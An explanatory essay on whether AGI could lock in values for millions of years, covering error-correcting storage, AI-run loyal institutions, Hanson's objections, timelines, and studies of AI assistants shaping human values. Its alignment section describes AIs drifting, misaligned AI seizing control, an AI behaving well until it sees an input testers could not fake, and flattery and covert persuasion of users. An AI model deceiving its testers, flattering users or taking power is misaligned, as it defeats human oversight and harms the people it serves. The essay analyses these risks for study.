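People who can't foresee how values will change might still try to stop them from changing. Kings, churches and revolutionary parties have often tried, and most of their regimes are gone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that those who tried lacked the necessary technology and that AGI could provide it. They claim that people could use AGI to build institutions that would competently pursue any of a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

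### Why regimes and creeds have not lasted

*AGI and Lock-in* sorts the causes of past instability into four overlapping groups, without claiming that the list is complete.

| Cause | Example | What could remove it after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems that don't age, or medicine that stops people from ageing |
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government |
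| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A lead so large that no invention could overturn it, or a time when nothing major is left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | AI soldiers and officials that never change sides |

Foreigners can unsettle a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

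It is unclear how much leaders' deaths matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged.

Both could be right, because removing one cause of collapse leaves the others. If each of the four causes had a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would last about 25 years on average. Curing ageing would raise that to only 33 years, and removing three of the causes would raise it to 100. To last for millions of years, a regime would have to deal with all four.

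### Storing values without losing them

Someone who wants people to follow her values a million years from now has to leave instructions for situations she never imagined, and writing is a poor way to do that. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they recorded too little of what they believed.

Finnveden and his co-authors suggest preserving minds as well as texts. One way would be whole-brain emulation, copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks as the person did. Another would be to have an AGI spend a long time discussing borderline cases with an institution's founders. Later generations could then ask the stored mind how to handle new situations, such as a new kind of henhouse.

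Computers occasionally corrupt what they store, and over a million years small errors would add up. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose that each copy of a stored 0 or 1 has a 1% chance per year of flipping to the wrong value, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flip. If *p* is the chance that one copy flips:

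chance that the majority is wrong = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, or about 1 in 3,400 instead of 1 in 100.

The copies also need regular repair. If nobody compared them for a century, each would have a 43% chance of being wrong by the end, and the majority would have a 40% chance, so voting would hardly help. It works much better if a computer takes the vote every year and corrects any copy that disagrees:

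| Number of copies | Chance of error after one year | Chance of error after a century of yearly votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote possible) | 1% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the yearly error rate roughly thirtyfold. Voting can also protect calculations if several machines run each part and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion would roughly double it.

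These figures assume that copies fail independently. If a single event, such as a sabotaged update, has a 0.1% chance each year of corrupting every copy, adding copies can't bring the yearly risk below 0.1%. Keeping copies on different continents, and eventually on different planets, protects them against local accidents but not against someone who can reach them all.

#### What the copies cannot settle

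Storing words perfectly does not settle what they mean. Suppose computers preserve the sentence "no one may keep a hen in a cage" for ten thousand years. A farmer then breeds birds that descend from hens but can't feel pain, and keeps them in an open field where an implant stops them from leaving. Even if every copy of the sentence is identical, people would still have to decide whether the field is a cage.

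In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares consulting a stored AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The comparison also shows a difficulty, because Madison and Hamilton disagreed in 1791 about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would bring back several copies of the stored mind, brief each one differently, and have them discuss the right answer. This makes the result depend less on how anyone presents the case. But if the order in which people learn things can change their conclusions, the copies may still disagree after a long discussion, and someone will have to choose between their answers.

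*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will fit poorly with the new situations that advanced AI creates, and that an AI's values would need to be revised continuously through its dealings with others. This criticism applies most to written principles, since a stored mind can judge cases its founders never discussed. But such a mind might stop giving the founders' answers if it kept revising its values, or give answers they would have come to regret if it never did.

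### Institutions that never change sides

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people have aims of their own. The next step in the argument is that rulers could replace these people with "aligned" AI systems, meaning systems that competently pursue the goals their makers intended.

Nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but Finnveden and his co-authors think lock-in requires only a fairly simple version of alignment. It would be enough to align human-level AI rather than a superintelligence. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban any unaligned AI that might outcompete its own. The AI's values might not have to match the founders' exactly, if the founders preferred a small error now to the unpredictable values of many generations of descendants.

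In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect regimes to find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. They add that AI could help countries make promises they couldn't take back, such as to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction even if retaliating would hurt them too.

Copying a loyal human seems less promising. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy would want its own happiness. The copies could then come into conflict, and their government might not stay united for long.

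Values could still become permanent if people fail to solve the alignment problem. According to the paper, building powerful AI without solving it would most likely leave misaligned AI systems in control. Those systems' values, rather than any human's, could then guide the long-run future.

### Whether an AI that learns would keep its goals

An AI that governs has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. If those goals were stored in a separate file, engineers could protect them with error correction alone. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and the AI's may be too.

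Goals also depend on concepts, which can change. Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting hens and then learns so much biology that it no longer finds it useful to sort birds into species. It isn't clear what the AI would then protect.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that individual systems might drift, and describe how an institution could stop this from changing what it does:

- For an important decision, it could start up a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know.
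- It could often return AIs that do routine work to an earlier, well-tested state.
- AIs that need long experience could work under supervisors that have been through less and so have had less chance to drift.
- Testers could put copies through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

A known gap in testing is that an AI might behave well until it sees something its testers couldn't have faked, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The suggested solutions are to supervise the AI closely whenever such an input appears, or to read its intentions directly, if researchers can learn to do that.

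Majority votes among AI copies with different histories would cancel out random drift. But if a good argument persuades every copy that the founders were wrong about hens, they will all vote the same way. The founders might see this as a malfunction, while the woman who cares about hens might see it as moral progress. A cautious institution could keep such arguments away from its AIs. It might also halt technological progress, but then it could be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

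This is probably the weakest step in the argument. The methods look good enough to catch a few systems that go wrong in different ways, but they protect less well against a change that affects every system, including those that do the testing.

### Holding off rivals and disasters

The last step assumes that an institution has uncontested economic and military power. It could run loyal AIs that far outnumber people and use them to stop anyone from building a rival. In the extreme case, it could assign an AI to watch each person all the time.

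In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year. Using that much computing power to watch each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold fall in price would bring the cost down to about 7% of that output. Finnveden and his co-authors report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade.

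They doubt so much surveillance would be necessary. An institution might only have to prevent others from acquiring very destructive weapons and from escaping into space to build a rival civilisation. Its loyal AIs would have no reason to join a popular revolt, so it might not need to censor ideas.

Natural disasters also matter over such long periods. Ord puts the chance that one destroys humanity's future at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would add up to about 63% over a million years. An AI civilisation should be much safer. After an asteroid strike, for example, it wouldn't need crops and could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

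#### How confident the authors are

| Claim, assuming that AGI exists | The authors' confidence |
|---|---|
| An institution could preserve information and fend off disasters and rivals | The arguments "seem solid" |
| Its AIs could be aligned and stay aligned | Less certain: they know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't rule out every source of drift |
| A civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
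| A society could be stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside; they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% |

They are especially confident that lock-in could last millions of years, partly because a civilisation could survive that long even if it stagnated completely. The easiest lock-in to achieve may therefore be a society in which nobody invents anything or changes their mind, which few people would want.

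### Other ways for values to persist

*Persistent Path-Dependence* responds to the view that, unless humanity goes extinct, the effects of present actions will eventually disappear. MacAskill accepts the argument that AGI-run institutions could give early events lasting effects, and he adds several other ways this could happen.

Immortality is one way values could become permanent. If people stop ageing or upload their minds, those who hold power when AGI arrives could still hold it millions of years later.

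Even if rulers still died, they could design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AIs whose preferences people choose, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then ensure that his subjects sincerely approved of him, so he would not need a secret police. The same technology could make values permanent in a free country if parents gave their children the accepted morality of the day. MacAskill worries that this would end moral progress if such progress depends on new generations replacing old ones, as Max Planck suggested scientific progress does.

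People might also modify their own minds. A religious zealot could become incapable of doubting his faith, and neighbours might pressure each other to give up even the ability to hold unpopular opinions. Some of these changes would remove any wish to undo them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

Values could persist even with no single ruler if technology favoured defence, so that taking territory required far more resources than holding it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but MacAskill thinks the advantage might last in space. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Allocating them first come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour the richest. Settlement could also start early, since he estimates that the energy the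 sun gives off in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

#### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could take power before it had the means to rule forever, and gain them later. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

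If each stage is twice as long as the one before, the government would have ruled for about 1.3 million years after 17 stages. If it has a 10% risk of losing power at every stage, its chance of lasting that long is only 17%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance is about 81%, and it stays there however many stages follow. Reaching escape velocity therefore requires the risk per stage to keep falling quickly.

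The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to pass it. He suggests that the American founders might have passed it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-run institutions on liberal ideas. The founders' values would persist only loosely, since some founders owned slaves and the institutions presumably wouldn't allow slavery.

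#### What "about a third" means

MacAskill thinks the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance, the average squared distance from the expected outcome, measures how spread out the possible outcomes are.

In the urn model, the fall in variance follows from the rules, whereas MacAskill's figure is a personal judgement that he doesn't derive from data or a formal model. Nor does his figure mean that there is a one-in-three chance of lock-in, because very different scenarios can reduce variance by the same amount. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, so that the variance is 2,500. If this century had a one-third chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changed nothing, the expected variance would fall by a third, to about 1,667. It would fall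 by about the same amount if this century were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. Only the first case involves a real risk of permanent lock-in, since the second leaves a lot for later generations to decide.

### How soon AGI might arrive

MacAskill's expectation that much could be settled this century depends partly on AGI arriving in time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI.

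Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. AIs that excel at that work might still be slowed in other fields by the need to collect data.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel answered in April and May 2026, so its members hadn't seen METR's estimate. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Their underestimates are a reason to take the earlier dates seriously.

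None of these forecasts gives a date for lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that developing AI stable enough for lock-in could take more time after AGI arrives. AIs that seized power themselves might not wait for people to finish that work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

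### Hanson's objections

MacAskill made an earlier version of this argument in *What We Owe the Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) objected that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values or control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it often stops working properly as the systems around it change.

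A reader replied that firms do age, as their founders leave and they lose what made them successful. If that is why firms change, a firm that could keep its founder, or restore its founder from a backup, might change much less. The software example is harder to answer, because a perfect backup of an old program can still be useless on a new computer.

Hanson also thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could lead to a takeover. In this scenario, often called "foom", a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson has long doubted that this will happen, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical that self-improving AI will lead to a sudden leap.

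This objection is less of a problem for *AGI and Lock-in*, because the paper considers what would happen if most of the world's powers agreed to set up a lasting institution. It is more serious for MacAskill's later claim that one country or alliance will probably come to dominate. He expects AI to speed up growth so much that a small lead could become decisive, which is much less likely if progress stays gradual.

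Hanson thinks that if nobody takes over, competition might eventually make the fittest values the most common. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this wouldn't happen if AIs with different ultimate goals were equally good at building factories and winning wars. No set of values would then give an advantage, and the values of whoever started with the most power might stay dominant. Much of the disagreement depends on whether values would still affect an AI's performance. An AI that cared about hens, for example, might forgo cheap eggs, which could put it at a disadvantage.

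Hanson also points out that even a power that dominated Earth would probably face alien competitors in about a billion years. The other authors accept that aliens could end a lock-in, but for people alive now, a billion-year lock-in would be much the same as a permanent one.

### From feasible to likely

Even if lock-in becomes feasible, almost everyone might refuse to build an institution that they couldn't alter if they changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave this possibility open, and they think getting rival powers to agree would be a bigger obstacle than the expense.

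They also give reasons why people might want lasting institutions. AGI could bring so many inventions and wars within a few years that leaders would have to make society much more stable just to live out their natural lifespans. Making it even more stable might then take little extra effort. MacAskill adds that people have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But purges often fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I was executing Catholics.

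A more general argument is that even a small yearly chance of lock-in becomes large over enough time. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that society enters a state it will never leave, the chance that this happens is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. The yearly chance could fall as people learned to guard against lock-in, but keeping it close to zero forever would require lasting protections, which would themselves be a mild form of lock-in.

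### Locking in openness

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests, for example, international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

Hanson thinks this solution could itself cause lock-in, because an authority strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to halt change worldwide for a long reflection, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He expects such an authority would make values converge much faster than competition would. This is a serious objection to a world government with broad powers. It is a weaker objection to a narrow rule, such as a ban on armies of AIs that obey a single person, although someone would still have to enforce that rule.

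AGI might make it easier to build the institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman favour, which change only through endorsed processes such as voting or reflection. For instance, AI guards could prevent a coup but still obey a newly elected government. AIs could also enforce a treaty between two countries. MacAskill thinks such treaties could help both sides avoid war and needn't last indefinitely. But an expiry date is only a partial safeguard, because a government could use the time before it to ensure that the treaty is renewed.

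The endorsed sources of change can also conflict. Suppose an institution aims to stay in power, to obey the public and to leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads the public to want a different institution, the existing one can't do all three. A really open institution would give up power, so its founders would have to rank staying in power below the other two aims from the start.

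Protecting the vote wouldn't be enough if people could design the voters. If ten billion people shared the vote with a hundred billion AIs that one company had built to agree with it, elections could continue forever without any chance of a different result. To stay open, an institution would therefore need rules about who may create new voters, what preferences the creators may build in, and how much they may shield those voters from opposing arguments. If the woman wanted her descendants to be free to reconsider the cage ban, she would have to accept a rule against designing descendants who could never vote to repeal it.

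## Models, simulations and usage data on AI and changing values

Values could also stop changing without anyone intending it. AI systems learn people's values from what people write and which answers they prefer, and people then ask those systems for advice. Advice that reflects people's existing views may keep those views from changing. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes how AI can influence people's behaviour before anyone records that behaviour as "human" data for training the next AI. It calls the long-run effects "genuinely unknown". So far, equations and simulations have given more cause for worry than experiments on people.

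### An assistant that remembers old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, imagine a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. The simplest version of their model has one user and three quantities:

- *V* is what the user values now.
- *M* is the assistant's record of the user's values.
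- *E* is the set of values that would serve the user best in present conditions.

The first two change according to these rules:

rate of change of *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Here *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its record, *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates the record.

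Suppose *E* moves at a constant speed *v*. Eventually *V* and *M* move at that speed too, each a fixed distance behind. The second rule then gives *V* − *M* = *v*/*λ*. Putting this into the first rule gives *v* = −*αv*/*λ* + *w*(*E* − *V*), so the user's lag is:

*E* − *V* = *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

With the researchers' usual settings of *α* = *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002, the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04.

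| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Speed of updating (*λ*) | User's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.044 |

An assistant that updates quickly does little harm in this model, even if it has some influence. A badly out-of-date record does much more.

The lag doubles only if *E* keeps moving in one direction. In the simulations, *E* usually takes small steps in random directions, so it often moves back towards the user. In that case, under the same two rules, the assistant's pull increases the typical distance between *V* and *E* by a third, from about 0.0064 to about 0.0085.

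#### Sudden changes and the trust trap

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated shocks, in which *E* suddenly jumps by 0.8. They counted the steps people took to regain 90% of their earlier average utility, a measure of how well their values suit their conditions. Recovery took longer when assistants pulled harder, and much longer when *α* was above 0.25 and *λ* below 0.1. After a bigger jump of 1.5, people recovered quickly if their assistants pulled weakly (*α* = 0.1), but those whose assistants pulled strongly (*α* = 0.5) were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later.

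What the researchers call value lock-in is a delay, since they prove that the effects of any shock eventually fade as long as people keep learning. In the one-user equations, the gap after a shock shrinks to a tenth in about 46 steps without an assistant, 98 with *α* = 0.1 and 287 with *α* = 0.5. The delay could still matter if some other event locked values in before people caught up. But the settings are assumptions rather than measurements, and the model doesn't specify how long a step lasts.

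People in the model stop using an assistant if its record no longer matches their values. The chance that they use it is:

e^(−5(*V* − *M*)²)

With the usual settings, *V* − *M* is 0.02, so they use the assistant 99.8% of the time. That gap doesn't depend on *α*, so they would use the assistant just as often if it pulled much harder. The researchers call this a "trust trap". A farmer whose assistant remembers that he approves of cages will find that it agrees with him, and he may take this as a sign that it is reliable. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch that develops.

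The delay can also spread to institutions. In one extension, *E* partly follows what people value, as laws and customs do. If institutions adjust to people as fast as people learn from experience, conditions change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. Assistants with the usual settings lower that from half to a third.

### Whether people should follow the moving target

In this model, *E* is right by definition. Utility is highest when a person's values match *E*, and anything that slows their approach to *E* counts as a loss. The researchers prove that the total error rises with *α* when *E* moves steadily, which is unsurprising given that definition.

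If eggs became scarce and society drifted back towards cages, then in the model, accepting cages would be the new optimum and the woman who cares about hens would be badly adapted. An assistant that reminded her of her earlier views would lower her score, even though by her own standards it would have protected her from value drift.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, and that stronger ties to past preferences might protect people when, for example, human rights are being eroded. The model can therefore predict that assistants would slow value change, but not whether slowing it would be bad.

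The same problem affects the researchers' main remedy, "adaptive alignment", in which an assistant reduces its pull when its user's values are far from *E*. The assistant would need to estimate *E*, and the researchers accept that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals. If the signal were majority opinion, the assistant would do less to hold the woman to her old values whenever most people disagreed with her. Updating the record faster seems safer, since it requires knowing only what the user thinks now, but the researchers warn that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth.

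The model also leaves out births and deaths, so it can't show the effect of new generations replacing old ones. Surveys suggest that much lasting change in values comes from this replacement, so the largest effect of AI assistants might be on children who grow up with them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI that learns from everybody, whereas each assistant in the DeepMind model learns from one person. *N* − 1 people and the AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking slightly inaccurate measurements. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result back. People treat its report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates.

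Let *λ*₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. (Neither is the *λ* of the DeepMind model.) Suppose one person's measurement is too high. The AI counts it with weight *λ*₁ and passes it to *N* − 1 people, who each count it with weight *λ*₂ and report back. After one round trip, the measurement's weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂.

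With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, this product is 0.81, and after ten round trips the echo has only 12% of its original weight. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21. The echo is then 6.7 times as strong after ten round trips and nearly 14,000 times as strong after fifty. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with an echo that grows exponentially. Everyone becomes increasingly sure of an answer that early errors determined, much as the first few draws largely settle Pólya's urn. The threshold is:

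(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1

At or below it, people eventually find the right answer. Above it, they settle on a wrong one.

Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so even a large population may not cross this threshold. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among everyone, (*N* − 1)*λ*₁ is 1 whatever the size of the group. False beliefs then lock in only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. People could also discount the AI's report if they knew it had learned from them.

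The theorem concerns questions with a true answer. It could apply to how much cages hurt hens, which matters to many people's views on farming. It is harder to apply to whether people should end predation. If there is no moral fact about that, no measurement can be too high or too low, and people can't lock in a false answer. Hearing their own opinions repeated might still lead them to agree and feel certain, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

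#### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on opinions by simulating 100 people, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. They took four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In each round, another copy of the model summarised everyone's opinions. The simulated people took this summary for an expert's view and then updated their own opinions.

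On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One run started with divided views on whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, with an average near the middle. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was at about 0.9.

This is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. All of them ran on the same language model, so the model's biases may have pushed them in the same direction. An authority that only averaged everyone's views would have brought them to the middle, so something other than double counting probably drove them to an extreme.

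Real people can also choose between AI systems. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) points to a different outcome, in which people with different politics use different systems and their feedback makes those systems less alike. Society could then split into several groups with little disagreement inside each.

### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website in 2023 and 2024. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied those concepts were.

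| What they tested | What happened to the variety of value-related concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | It fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 conversations | It rose |
| Change in trend when the website switched to an updated model | It turned downwards after all three updates on the main measure; other measures gave unclear results for the last GPT-3.5 update |
| Change among the most active 1% of users after updates | It fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant |

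The drops after updates are the most interesting result, because OpenAI trains new versions on newer human data. But the researchers don't know what caused the drops and call the evidence preliminary. The rise in GPT-3.5 conversations is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also a poor measure of their values, since someone who stops asking about religion may be just as devout.

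The people using the website may also have changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Individual users changed their habits very little, while changes across the population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. This resembles cohort replacement in opinion surveys. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* compared active users to try to rule out this effect, and the results of that comparison were weaker. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has unusually many expert users and automated requests, so it is not a good sample of ordinary conversations.

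Habits of using AI seem to form early. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 led them to experiment again. This path dependence in how people phrase requests reveals little about what they care about.

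#### Handing over moral judgements

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that people were handing their moral judgements over to Claude, for example by telling it that they trusted only its ethical guidance. Severe cases occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Problems of this general kind, including false beliefs and decisions handed over to the AI, were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 8% of those conversations had at least a moderate potential for such problems.

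The researchers found no conversation in which someone had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. This finding is only slightly reassuring. They could detect such cases only if the person came to regret the judgement and said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed would probably not regret it.

Two findings from users' ratings of conversations are more worrying. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, but the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. If developers train AI on such ratings, they may teach it to make moral judgements for people who like leaving those judgements to AI.

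### Experiments on people

Unlike chat logs, experiments can show whether AI causes people's values to change. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

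After talking to any of the three AIs, people gave more weight to personal aims, such as success and independence, relative to tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with people who had only read the list. The effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, in a session that typically lasted about half an hour.

A brief shift could still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation, but it is very different from a lasting change in values. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values became more alike. Their sample was better suited to detecting a shift in the average than a narrowing of the range, so they could have missed some narrowing.

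Chatbots instructed to persuade seem to have longer-lasting effects. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues' *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 adults in Hong Kong, most of them young, used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. A second chatbot discussed other scenarios without arguing about morality.

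| Chatbot's aim | Average rating before | Straight after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| No persuasion (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. But the design makes the effect hard to measure, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again. The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, while ratings in the comparison group started near the middle and had less room to move. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the effect. Even so, people changed their minds only about a few particular acts, and their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently.

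*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a longer field experiment that found a smaller effect. An AI system covertly argued for one side on universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. Views on one policy are not the same as values, but one might expect them to be easier to change than values are.

An AI's influence could grow as people get to know it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated conversations, reports that people felt closer to the AI and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. It didn't measure whether they adopted its values.

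These modest effects fit the panel studies, which found that adults' views tend to return to a settled level. The effects could still be large for people whose views have not yet settled. A trial that followed teenagers for several years would be more informative than another short one with adults, but it would be much harder to run and would raise ethical problems.

### Training AI to follow moral change

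In 2024, *ProgressGym* proposed that developers train AI to keep up with moral change instead of copying the values of one moment. It called this "progress alignment" and tested it with its own language models, trained on texts from nine centuries. One task was to match each century's values as they changed, and another was to anticipate the values of later centuries. In a third, the AI's answers also influenced the model that stood in for people, and the paper measured how far that model moved towards the values of later centuries.

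The researchers compared retraining the AI on each century's values with extending past trends into the future. Extending a trend in a straight line usually did worse than retraining, while a more complicated forecast sometimes did best. The researchers call these results exploratory. More than 99% of the documents were in English, and the models reproduced historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

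The scoring also has the same weakness as *E* in the DeepMind model. *ProgressGym* presents its approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress, but the second and third tasks reward an AI for getting closer to later values. If people's values had got worse over some century, an AI would have scored well for speeding up the decline.

The proposal seems to have had few direct successors. Tianyi Qiu, who led it, later co-wrote *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which studies the danger of lock-in more than the remedy. The closest later idea is probably the adaptive alignment proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, although it responds to present conditions rather than trying to predict future ones.

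#### What developers write about their models' values

AI companies now publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has a "Model Spec", and Anthropic published a new version of its "constitution" in January 2026. Tomašev and colleagues think an AI's values are easier to inspect and revise when they are written down as principles than when the AI learns them only from people's ratings.

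They quote a passage in which Anthropic says that clear rules are predictable but can lead to bad results in unforeseen cases, while judgement "can adapt to novel situations". This flexibility is in how an AI applies its values, and the values themselves needn't change. An AI with a fixed concern for animals could use good judgement about a new kind of henhouse without reconsidering how much animals matter.

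A shared document also creates a risk that personal records don't. In another extension of the DeepMind model, each assistant's record moves partly towards its user's values and partly towards a single set of values chosen by the developer. Suppose the best values for two communities are at +1 and −1, and the developer's are at 0. If the developer's values affect each record as strongly as the user's do, and the other settings are unchanged, the communities end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet.

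Revising the document would change the view that both communities move towards, but they would still converge. Researchers have tried writing the principles through public deliberation, which gives more people a say in what that view is. But if a company later changed the principles on animals in its document, its assistants could start shifting all their users towards the new position at the same time, whether or not anyone had given those users a reason to change their minds.
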